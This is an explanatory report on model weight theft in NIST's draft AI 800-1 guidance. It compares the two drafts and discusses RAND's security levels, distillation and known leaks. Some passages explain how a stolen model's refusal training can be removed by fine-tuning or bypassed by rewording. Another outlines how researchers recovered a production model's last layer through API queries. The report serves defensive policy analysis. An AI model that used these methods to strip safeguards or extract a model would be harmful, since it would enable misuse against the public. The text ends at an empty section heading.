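# Model weight theft as a misuse risk in NIST AI 800-1

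## What is NIST AI 800-1, and why does it treat stolen weights as a misuse risk?

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary U.S. government guidance on how to keep people from using powerful general-purpose AI models to do serious harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote it. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that publishes technical standards and measurement methods. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out in July 2024. In both drafts, one of seven objectives concerns theft of the model, especially its weights, the learned numbers that define a trained model.

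NIST AI 800-1 applies to "dual-use foundation models", a term from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The term means a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what malicious actors could already do with other tools.

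### The two drafts

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for developers of these models, covering adversarial testing and the management of safety and security. A presidential national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 gave the institute a second mandate, to issue guidance on testing for and managing the models' risks. Neither document made the guidelines binding, and NIST presents the practices as examples that a developer may replace with others.

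Both drafts mainly address a model's initial developer, which knows the design best and decides how others first get access to the model. The second draft adds a section on other companies, such as cloud providers and platforms that host models for download. Each objective is an outcome to aim for, and the practices listed under it are suggested ways to achieve it. Each practice has recommendations for carrying it out and a list of documents that could show what the developer did.

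| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
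| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

NIST announced the first draft on July 26, 2024 and took comments until September 9, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded. NIST released the second draft on January 15, 2025 and took comments until March 15. Its announcement of that draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists changes including more emphasis on marginal risk, revisions to make the guidance more useful to developers of open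 models, and two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse.

### Where the document stands in late 2026

The second draft appears to be the latest version. A March 2026 update to the journalist Jeremy Werner's article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) identifies it as the updated version and describes the guidance as still active as of August 2025. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that NIST planned to use the text, still labeled "Draft NIST AI 800-1", as one basis for AI security overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. NIST has also issued a later document in the same series, AI 800-4.

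President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft came out. That removed the document's main legal basis, but the guidance had never been binding.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) traces the center back to the original institute. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is not in a strong position to finish the work it inherited. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that a White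 House office had recently begun supervising it informally.

The agency has since resumed some publishing. On November 24 it asked for comments on a new draft, SP 2400-801, which is numbered outside the AI 800 series. It introduced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it, and the second draft of 800-1 also discusses it at length.

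### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Most customers of a large AI developer don't have access to the model's weights. They use the model through an API, which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the replies. Each request is tied to an account. Software on the server may screen the request before the model uses its weights to compute a reply, and may screen the reply before the customer receives it. The developer can log all of this, change the model quickly, or close the account.

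Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, with no screening or logging unless they set it up. They can also fine-tune the copy, changing its weights by training it further on new data.

NIST's testing advice reflects this difference. Both drafts ask red teams, the testers who play the attacker, to consider each level of access, from limited use of an API to possession of the code and parameters, and to find the lowest level at which they succeed. The definition of a dual-use foundation model also depends on what the underlying model can do, so serving a model with technical safeguards does not exempt it.

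### Which safeguards survive a theft

The developer applies filters, monitoring, account bans and rollback on its side of the API, so someone who steals the weights escapes all of them. Filters are usually separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Stealing the weights does not give a thief these programs, and a thief who steals them too can leave them switched off. NIST acknowledged in the first draft that malicious actors can avoid monitoring by running a model independently, and suggested that developers look for other signs of the harm. Account bans don't work because a thief doesn't need an account.

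Rollback means withdrawing a model, or returning to an earlier version, after misuse is discovered. It changes what the developer serves but doesn't affect copies held elsewhere. In Appendix B of the second draft, NIST warns that once weights are widely available, options to roll back the model or prevent further sharing and modification are "severely limited". NIST is describing there weights that a developer has chosen to publish. A thief may instead keep the copy private, so fewer people can misuse it, but the developer may then not know that the copy exists or who is running it. If the thief posts the weights online, a hosting platform can take them down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep their copy.

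Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy still tends to decline harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove that tendency. NIST warns in both drafts that customers allowed to fine-tune a model through an API can make it refuse dangerous requests less often. A thief can do the same without anyone monitoring the training data. Fine-tuning may not be necessary, because NIST describes safeguards as often brittle. Models trained to refuse will often comply when someone rewords the request or adds text to it, and an attacker with a stolen copy can try as many wordings as they like. Both drafts list the option of training a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove through later fine-tuning, but NIST says only that this makes removal "more difficult" and gives no figure for how much work it adds.

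Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to partly survive theft. The developer leaves dangerous material, such as data on viruses and toxins, out of training, so the model never learns some of what an attacker wants. Appendix D of the second draft, on chemical and biological misuse, lists as a limitation that someone who has exfiltrated the weights can fine-tune the model on the excluded data. How much protection remains depends on whether the thief has the data, skill and computing power to do this. The same appendix distinguishes states, with their expert scientists and specialized facilities, from lone actors with little expertise, and filtering should hold up better against lone actors. Filtering is also imperfect before any theft, because a model may generalize from the biology it learned to the biology its developer withheld.

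Neither draft includes an experiment testing how well a model's safeguards still work after someone takes its weights. The sorting above is based on where each safeguard operates and on NIST's own descriptions. This evidence is nearly conclusive for filters, monitoring, bans and rollback. For refusal training and data filtering, the effort a thief would need has to be measured, and it will vary from model to model.

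Some protections lie outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, and even a thief with full control of a model still has to get past that screening. NIST stresses that serious harm often requires physical infrastructure and materials that a model cannot provide. Theft therefore matters most when the thief has everything else needed to cause harm and only the developer's safeguards kept the model from helping.

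This explains why the drafts treat theft as a misuse risk and don't mention the developer's commercial loss. NIST treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and size. A developer may judge a dangerous model acceptable to offer because filters, monitoring and bans make misuse improbable, but that judgment applies to the model as served through the API. Appendix E, on cyber misuse, advises developers to consider whether their security is good enough wherever unauthorized access would subvert "key assumptions" about managing misuse, such as the assumption that an API controls access to the model. The appendix adds that people who want a model for hacking may be able to steal it by hacking, so the thief and the misuser can easily be the same person. NIST therefore advises developers to weigh the risk of theft before building such a model and to secure the weights accordingly.

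### From "model theft" to "unauthorized access"

The new title of Objective 3 overstates how much its subject has broadened and its obligation has loosened. The first draft already recommended that developers prevent theft only "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", so "if necessary" moves an existing condition into the title. The condition makes sense because a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no secret copy to protect.

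The glossary definitions also changed little in scope. In 2024 NIST defined model theft as unauthorized access to information that substantially helps someone recreate a model or its dangerous capabilities, with code and weights as examples. It also included bypassing security measures to use the model, so a person could commit "model theft" without taking anything. The 2025 definition of unauthorized access has the same two parts in almost the same words. The text of the objective did expand. The first draft mentioned only information and assets that would let someone recreate the model, while the second also covers access to the model itself.

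In a footnote, NIST distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use. Unauthorized access is generally an intrusion into a system to which the intruder "has not been granted any access", while unauthorized use is the misuse of legitimate access. NIST's examples of unauthorized use are jailbreaking a model, which means using prompts to get around its safeguards, and violating its terms of service.

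Suppose a company opens ordinary paid accounts with a rival's AI service, sends it millions of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. The company doesn't break in or take the original weights from the developer's servers, but its new model may have some of the original's dangerous capabilities and none of its filters or bans.

The glossary definition can be read to cover this. It includes obtaining, without permission, information that substantially aids in recreating a model *or its capabilities*. Answers in bulk could well be such information, but it is less clear that the buyer lacked permission. If the terms of service forbid using answers to train a competing model, the buyer has broken them, but the developer did sell the answers. The case looks simpler under the footnote's wording, because a paying customer has been granted access and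 breaking the terms of service is unauthorized use.

Read strictly, the footnote would also exclude threats that Objective 3 plainly includes. The objective's recommendations cover insiders, some of whom are authorized to open the files they steal. They also cover extraction attacks, in which someone queries a model to recover part of it or information that helps to copy it. An attacker can do that from an ordinary account. However, the footnote includes the word "generally" and refers readers to the glossary for the full definition.

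Plain distillation probably counts as unauthorized use, because the footnote explicitly mentions terms-of-service violations, while recovering the weights through queries probably counts as unauthorized access, because the recommendations mention extraction attacks. The draft states no boundary between the two. A buyer who opens accounts under false names after being banned by the developer comes closer to bypassing a security measure, and so to unauthorized access. The first draft had no such footnote, which left more room to call distillation theft, so the later draft may cover less on this point despite its broader title.

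Whether distillation counts as unauthorized access or unauthorized use determines which part of the guidance applies. Unauthorized access calls for the security measures in Objective 3 and, if the risk becomes too high, a halt to development. Unauthorized use calls for the safeguards and monitoring in Objectives 5 and 6. The measures for unauthorized use fit distillation better because the copier has to keep querying the model through the API. Filters can keep the most dangerous answers out of the copier's training data, and the developer may notice an unusual volume of requests in the logs and can close the accounts. These measures must be applied during the copying, because closing an account doesn't affect a model the copier has already trained.

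## How should a developer judge the risk of theft, and when should it halt development?

A developer can settle on filters and monitoring shortly before release, because outsiders cannot use the model until then. But training produces usable weights along the way, and a thief can take them even if the developer never releases the model. Both drafts therefore recommend that developers assess the risk of theft early and delay building some models until they can protect them.

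### Estimating the chance of theft

Practice 3.1 in both drafts starts from the threat profiles that the developer drew up under Objective 1. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, for what task, and with what harm. One capability may need several profiles. NIST's example is automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organization and a state might use in different ways. In the second draft, the developer first considers whether unauthorized access would create misuse risk or significantly increase it, and estimates the risk only if it would.

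The developer considers each actor's motives and sophistication. The first draft also lists resources and tactics. Actors who are better at stealing a model often have less to gain from it. A state with its own weapons scientists may be the most capable thief and gain the least. In Appendix D of the second draft, NIST notes that some actors already have a high chance of success without a model, so access to one changes less for them. A lone actor might gain far more but have little chance of stealing the model.

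A developer who multiplies a state's chance of stealing the model by a lone actor's benefit from it will usually overstate the risk. The exception is when a skilled thief sells the weights or posts them online, and an unskilled actor then uses them to cause harm. Practice 3.1 has no step for this case, so a developer would have to write it up as a separate threat profile.

Compliance with security standards is the next piece of evidence. The first draft refers only to "applicable cybersecurity best practices". The second names two NIST documents as examples: Special Publication 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls, and the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. Compliance means that certain controls are in place, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular attacker couldn't get around them. NIST treats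 it as one input among several.

Insiders make it harder to rank actors by sophistication. Under both drafts, developers should consider people who work on the model and either act maliciously themselves or help an outside attacker. A criminal group with modest technical skills becomes much more dangerous if it bribes an engineer who has access to the weights.

The developer can also test its defenses by hiring cybersecurity red teams and penetration testers to try to break into its systems. (These are different from the red teams that try to make a model misbehave.) In both drafts, NIST asks developers only to "consider" such tests, and the second draft adds "when relevant". The tests can reveal weaknesses, but a failed break-in doesn't prove that the weights are safe, because a state can spend more time and money than any hired team. For tests of a model's safeguards, NIST recommends comparing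 the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker and allowing for the gap. Practice 3.1 doesn't include that advice for break-in tests, where the gap may well be wider.

The only record either draft suggests for this practice is a summary of the evidence, including the results of any red-team exercises and penetration tests. A developer could write that summary without giving a numerical estimate of the chance of theft.

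### Comparing the risk with a limit

Under Practice 3.2 of the first draft, a developer that plans to train a model with greater dangerous capabilities predicts those capabilities before training by comparing the planned model with existing ones. It combines the prediction with its estimate of the probability of theft, then compares the result with the limit on misuse risk it set under Objective 2. If the risk is too high, the developer adjusts or halts development, improves its security and assesses the risk again. NIST also tells developers to revisit the estimate periodically, and before any decision that may significantly increase the capabilities of concern.

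NIST gives no formula or limit. The developer sets the limit and may weigh the model's expected benefits when setting it. The simplest way to combine two probabilities is to multiply them, and the invented figures below show how this could work. The example covers one thief and one kind of serious harm, and the developer's limit is a 0.5% risk per year.

| Invented case | Yearly chance of theft | Chance of serious harm that the theft adds | Yearly risk | Result |
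|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current security | 5% | 20% | 1% | Over the limit |
| Better security | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | Under the limit |
| Current security, marginal risk only | 5% | 20% − 15% = 5% | 0.25% | Under the limit |

In the last row, the thief would have a 15% chance of causing the same harm with other models. Stealing this one raises the chance to 20%, so the theft adds only five percentage points, and the developer passes without having improved its security.

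A compliance review and a few penetration tests are probably too imprecise to distinguish a 2% chance of theft from a 3% chance, but that difference can determine whether the developer should halt. If theft has a 20% chance of leading to harm, the risk reaches the 0.5% limit when the chance of theft is 2.5%. A developer who believes that better security has cut the chance of theft to 2% will go ahead. If the true figure is 3%, the risk is 0.6% and the developer should have halted.

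If the developer counts only marginal risk, the estimated chance of theft matters less, because it would have to reach 10% before the risk reached the limit. But the decision now depends on the estimate of what the thief could do with other models. If the thief's chance of success with those models is really 8%, the theft adds 12 percentage points, the yearly risk is 0.6%, and the developer is over the limit again.

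NIST warns in both drafts that developers also can't reliably predict dangerous capabilities from a model's size, data or computing power. When a forecast is uncertain and significant risk is possible, NIST suggests measuring capabilities periodically during development, which reduces the need to forecast them.

One sensible response is to aim well below the limit. Both drafts recommend considering such a safety margin in deployment decisions, and a larger one where risks are more severe or less certain. Objective 3 doesn't mention a margin, but the same reasoning applies to theft. If the developer in the example aimed for half its limit, or 0.25%, the better security would no longer be enough, and the chance of theft would have to fall to 1.25%.

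A developer also has to decide whether to assess the risk from each threat profile separately or combine them. The first draft recommends a limit for each profile, while Practice 3.2 refers to "overall misuse risk from model theft". Three profiles with a 0.4% risk each would fall within their individual limits, but their combined risk would be about 1.2% if the risks are independent.

With errors this large, the calculation is most useful for finding which estimate determines the outcome, so that the developer can focus on improving it. The calculation also lets the developer compare its choices. Halving the chance of harm after theft, perhaps by filtering the training data, lowers the risk as much as halving the chance of theft.

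### The two versions of the halt

The second draft has no counterpart to the first draft's Practice 3.2. Its remaining content is in recommendation 3.2.5, under the practice on maintaining security.

| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where the condition on development appears | In the text of Objective 3 | In recommendation 3.2.5 |
| What leads to a halt | A risk assessment before development | Learning of an increased risk of unauthorized access |
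| When development can continue | When the risk is adequately managed and within the organization's defined thresholds | When the risk is adequately managed |
| When to reassess | Periodically, before decisions that may significantly increase dangerous capabilities, and with new security in place | As the developer implements security practices |
| Last resort in Appendix B | Not developing the model at all | Delaying development |

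The condition is almost unchanged. In both drafts, developers should build a model that relies on confidentiality only when the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated". But the first draft included this condition in the objective, while the second makes it a recommendation for meeting the objective, and NIST says that recommendations may not suit every case. A developer could now claim to meet Objective 3 without accepting the condition.

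The new trigger has a larger gap, because it applies only when the risk of theft increases. In the invented example, the chance of theft is 5% from the start. The first draft would have the developer halt, because the risk is twice its limit. Under the second, the sentence about halting doesn't apply, and only the general condition still restricts the developer. The trigger also depends on someone making the organization aware of the danger, which favors a developer that doesn't look hard for it. And it covers only the risk of access, so it doesn't apply when a model turns out far more capable than expected, which makes a theft more harmful but no more likely.

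The second draft deals more directly with sudden changes. If a developer discovers an intruder in its network halfway through training, or learns of a serious flaw in software it uses, Recommendation 3.2.5 calls for a response at that point. The first draft relies on periodic reviews to catch such problems.

NIST also changed the records it suggests. The first draft listed the theft-related risk assessments themselves, both periodic ones and those made before major decisions. The second draft keeps the summary of evidence from Practice 3.1 and a summary of security measures. These would not show whether the developer had ever compared the risk with a limit.

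The heading in Appendix B of the second draft still tells developers to stop developing a model that presents significant misuse risk, but the text under it recommends only delay. Delay is adequate if better security is coming. The text gives less guidance on a model that the developer can't realistically expect to secure, which would have to be delayed indefinitely.

Neither version of Objective 3 mentions that weights already on the developer's machines can still be stolen after development halts. Halting keeps the model from becoming more capable, but a developer that halts partway through training still has to secure or delete the weights it has.

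### When secrecy adds little protection

A model relies on confidentiality when its safety depends on outsiders not having the weights. Protection is "necessary" only for such models, not for those whose weights are already public or that have no dangerous capabilities. A model whose developer plans to publish the weights later falls in between, because a theft before release would prevent the developer from changing its mind if testing reveals a danger.

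Theft also adds less risk when an equally capable open-weight model is available. The first draft told developers to compare the help a model gives with the help available from other tools. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade group SIIA, suggested going further with a marginal-risk framework that distinguishes widely open models from more controlled ones. An open-weight model is a fair comparison for a stolen one because its user has the same freedom as someone who has stolen a model.

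Open-weight models are now less than a year behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best of them in cyber capabilities in October 2026, scored where the leading closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress. For capabilities overall, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Government testers obtained a similar range:

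- In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST's AI center, then called CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, and in cyber capabilities to one from February 2026.
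- For another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months.

The average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones can hide a large difference in one dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well models exploited 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3, which was about to become an open-weight model, never achieved it, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Someone who stole one of those closed models in July would have gained an ability that Kimi K3 did not show on this test.

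Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. By late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The browser and the test were different, so this doesn't prove that open models had caught up on V8. But a developer still relying on July's results would have underestimated what a thief could do without stealing a model.

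UK AISI cautions against drawing inferences from these cyber results about other capabilities, so a developer worried about biological misuse has to run the same biology tests on its own model and on the best open-weight models. These studies measure the lag of four to eight months from a closed model's release, but the weights exist before then, so a thief who takes them early gets a longer lead.

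The marginal risk from theft falls as open models catch up, even if the developer's security doesn't change. Over the same period, a thief's chance of causing harm without the stolen model rises, so total risk can grow while marginal risk falls. A lower marginal risk means that guarding an old model's weights now prevents less harm, which is a reason for the developer to move its strongest protection to its newest models.

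## What security do the drafts recommend, and would it stop a capable thief?

Practice 3.3 of NIST's first draft has six recommendations for protecting model weights, and Practice 3.2 of the second has five, most of them a sentence long. A developer who followed them with ordinary care would probably stop an amateur and make theft harder for a dishonest employee. The developer would stop a state only if it followed them far more strictly than either draft requires.

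### The recommended measures

Both drafts tie security to risk. In the first, NIST advised developers to raise security in proportion to a model's misuse risk and to how much controlling that risk depends on preventing theft. The second draft's Practice 3.2 calls for security "sufficient to prevent unauthorized access", but the text under that heading asks for practices "to the extent possible, commensurate with risk". A small company that interests a foreign intelligence service could do everything possible and still fail to prevent unauthorized access. In that case, NIST's remaining advice is to adjust or halt development.

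Both drafts recommend protections against exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a system, and give model weights as an example. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them over a network creates unusual traffic. If a developer capped the outgoing connection at one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to copy two terabytes. The cap mainly hinders remote hackers. It doesn't stop someone from leaving with the weights on a drive, and it is harder to set for a popular model, whose servers send out large volumes of legitimate replies.

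Restricting which employees can open the weights leaves an outsider with fewer people to bribe and fewer passwords to steal. The second draft adds two-party control, so nobody can open the weights without a second person's approval. NIST had suggested a similar rule in Appendix B of the first draft, requiring several employees to access a model together, but its purpose there was to keep staff from misusing the model. Two-party control can stop a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen account. It fails if two employees cooperate, if a hacker breaks the software that enforces the rule, or if someone has left another copy of the weights on a less protected machine.

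The first draft recommends considering U.S. government guidance and international standards without naming any. The second names SP 800-53 and the Secure Software Development Framework in its advice on assessing risk, but its advice on preventing theft cites them only in an endnote. SP 800-53 is broader, with controls for accounts, logging, buildings and staff, while the framework offers little protection against a bribed engineer. NIST publishes low, moderate and high baselines for choosing among the SP 800-53 controls, but neither draft recommends a baseline for a dangerous model.

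Many developers train and run their models on rented machines, so another company controls the building, the hardware and some of the staff who can reach it. In the second draft, NIST says that cloud companies can use physical and cybersecurity measures to protect weights, and can work with developers to keep those measures proportionate to misuse risk. It refers them to Objective 3 for details. In the first draft, NIST discusses cloud companies mainly as partners that may lead a model's deployment. Neither draft explains how to divide the work, so a developer and its cloud company could each assume that the other is watching for a particular kind of theft.

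### How the appendices scale security to the attacker

In Appendix D of the second draft, on chemical and biological misuse, NIST says that API restrictions and user verification can manage many of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated people. It adds that developers may not need the highest level of security for weights unless their threat assessment identifies sophisticated actors with large resources.

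That advice works only if the developer considers who might steal the weights as well as who might use them. A skilled thief can pass the weights on to others, so a developer worried about misuse by lone actors may still have to defend against theft by a much more capable group.

Appendix E, on cyber misuse, is stricter. It says developers should consider in their plans whether their security could keep out the cyber actors they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". It also recommends that they test their own networks and deployment systems by attacking them.

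The two appendices can apply to the same model, since a general-purpose model may help with both biology and hacking. It has only one set of weights, so the developer has to meet the stricter of the two standards.

### How much an extraction attack recovers

Both drafts recommend protection against extraction attacks and cite the same experiment. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API queries to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission.

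A language model converts a prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer, a matrix **W**, turns that list into one score for each token, or piece of a word, in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** × hidden state

**W** has *l* rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and *h* columns, where *h* is much smaller than *l*. In Meta's LLaMA models, *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. Each list of scores has 32,000 entries, but the lists can vary in only *h* independent directions. An attacker who collects the scores for more than *h* random prompts can find *h* by counting those directions with a singular value decomposition. The same calculation gives **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

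OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They compared each token with the reference, corrected for the bias, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of the last layer |
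|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the gpt-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data they had collected.

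The last layer is a small part of a model. It has about 131 million entries (4,096 × 32,000) in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, roughly 2% of the total, and about 0.4% of the total in the 65-billion-parameter version. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because the model's calculations are nonlinear. They found no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer.

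OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. The paper's proposed defenses include refusing queries that use both the bias and the log probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described the attacks on large language models as recovering "isolated components". That paper studied the theory of stealing much simpler models.

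NIST was right to include extraction, because the defenses can be as simple as removing an API option. But someone who wants a working copy of a dangerous model would do better to break in or to train a new model on the original's answers.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the U.S. research organization RAND, is the other main work that both drafts cite, and it covers break-ins in far more detail. It sets out what it would take to keep weights from increasingly capable thieves. It focuses on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

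RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies and six national security officials. It then listed 38 attack methods, in nine categories, that could be used to steal model weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to extortion and a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods.

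The experts rated each route from 1 to 5 according to how likely a single operation was to succeed with it, for each of five classes of attacker. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic security. RAND assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, then adjusted the levels after further consultation. A system at each level can probably withstand the following attackers:

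- **SL1:** amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders.
- **SL4:** standard operations by the most capable state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions.

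The ratings are rough summaries of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers but disagreed more about bribery, physical break-ins and what the strongest states can do, so the levels are better supported for criminals than for states. RAND thought it might be underestimating the threat, since many of its national security experts said most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

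Most of NIST's recommendations have a counterpart in these levels:

| NIST's recommendation | Where RAND has a similar measure |
|---|---|
| Follow the Secure Software Development Framework | SL2 |
| Limit internal access to the weights | SL1 in basic form, much stricter at SL3 |
| Two-party control | SL3 |
| Protect against extraction attacks | SL3, with a limit on queries from the same account |
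| Protect against moving the weights out | SL2 for monitoring copies, SL4 for output limits built into hardware |

A developer could follow every NIST recommendation and still be at SL2 or SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL4, RAND adds measures that neither NIST draft mentions, such as isolated storage for the weights, protection against eavesdropping on the equipment, and specialized hardware for every outside connection. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A developer that tests its defenses only against ordinary criminal methods will miss these routes.

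### Known leaks

RAND found that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recovery. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so neither leak appears to have begun with a break-in at the developer. Two-party control at either company would not have protected copies it had already given to others.

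RAND's count ends in 2024. A lack of public cases since then would be weak evidence that weights are safe, because skilled intruders often go undetected for years and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it.

### The missing standard

The main gap in NIST's guidance is that it sets no required level of security and gives no test for whether a developer has done enough. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both restrict access, monitor outgoing data, cite SP 800-53 and describe their security as commensurate with risk, even if one designed its security to stop criminals and the other to stop states. The summary of measures that NIST suggests keeping would show what each company had installed, but it might not show which thief the company expected to stop.

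The second draft widened this gap slightly. In Practice 2.2 of the first draft, NIST told developers to define security goals and a timeline for reaching them. In the corresponding recommendation in the second, it told them only to plan for the necessary information and physical security, "when appropriate".

NIST has good reasons to be flexible. Its guidance covers both large and small companies, and some of the models have weights that anyone can download. A fixed checklist can also become outdated, or lead a company to spend money on listed controls while leaving a weakness specific to its own systems unfixed. RAND similarly warns about prescriptive frameworks and says its own levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

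However, RAND also explains that companies left to set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of what robust security means. This flexibility is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money. It becomes a problem with dangerous models because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, so the company has less reason to pay for enough protection.

NIST could have narrowed the gap without prescribing controls by asking each developer to name the most capable attacker its security should stop and to give evidence that it would. That evidence would be imperfect. For example, a penetration test might show that a break-in costs $500,000, but a state that has already built the tools can reuse them for much less. Outsiders would still know the level of security the developer was aiming for and could challenge it.

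### What has followed

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach. The July 2025 version requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is a simple form of the marginal-risk comparison in NIST's second draft.

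California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a level of security, but it makes a company answerable for what it has published, which NIST's voluntary guidance cannot do.

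NIST's later work has remained flexible. Its Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. RAND had already observed that this framework, like similar ones, had moved from predefined levels toward letting each organization set its own requirements. The planned SP 800-53 overlays should be more specific about controls, but a list of controls doesn't by itself show which thieves they would stop.

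Some developers have been more explicit. In February 2025 Google DeepMind linked the security it recommends for particular dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programs that target the company with novel methods. That is close to RAND's SL3, except for the most skilled insiders. These are the companies' own descriptions of their targets, and outsiders would need test results to know whether the companies meet them.

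RAND has since applied the same approach to the ideas behind a model in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways a thief could learn a developer's methods. A person can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation. The paper says most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels, which is some reassurance about ordinary criminals.

Defenses against the most capable states still exist mostly as designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt, from 2026, to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements, describes the attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. These facilities would have limited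 connectivity and software that operators can't freely change. Those limits are hard to reconcile with a model that millions of customers use over the internet. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that RAND, in its 2024 study, doubted whether current methods could secure future models of that kind.

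## What did public commenters say about theft, and what changed afterwards?

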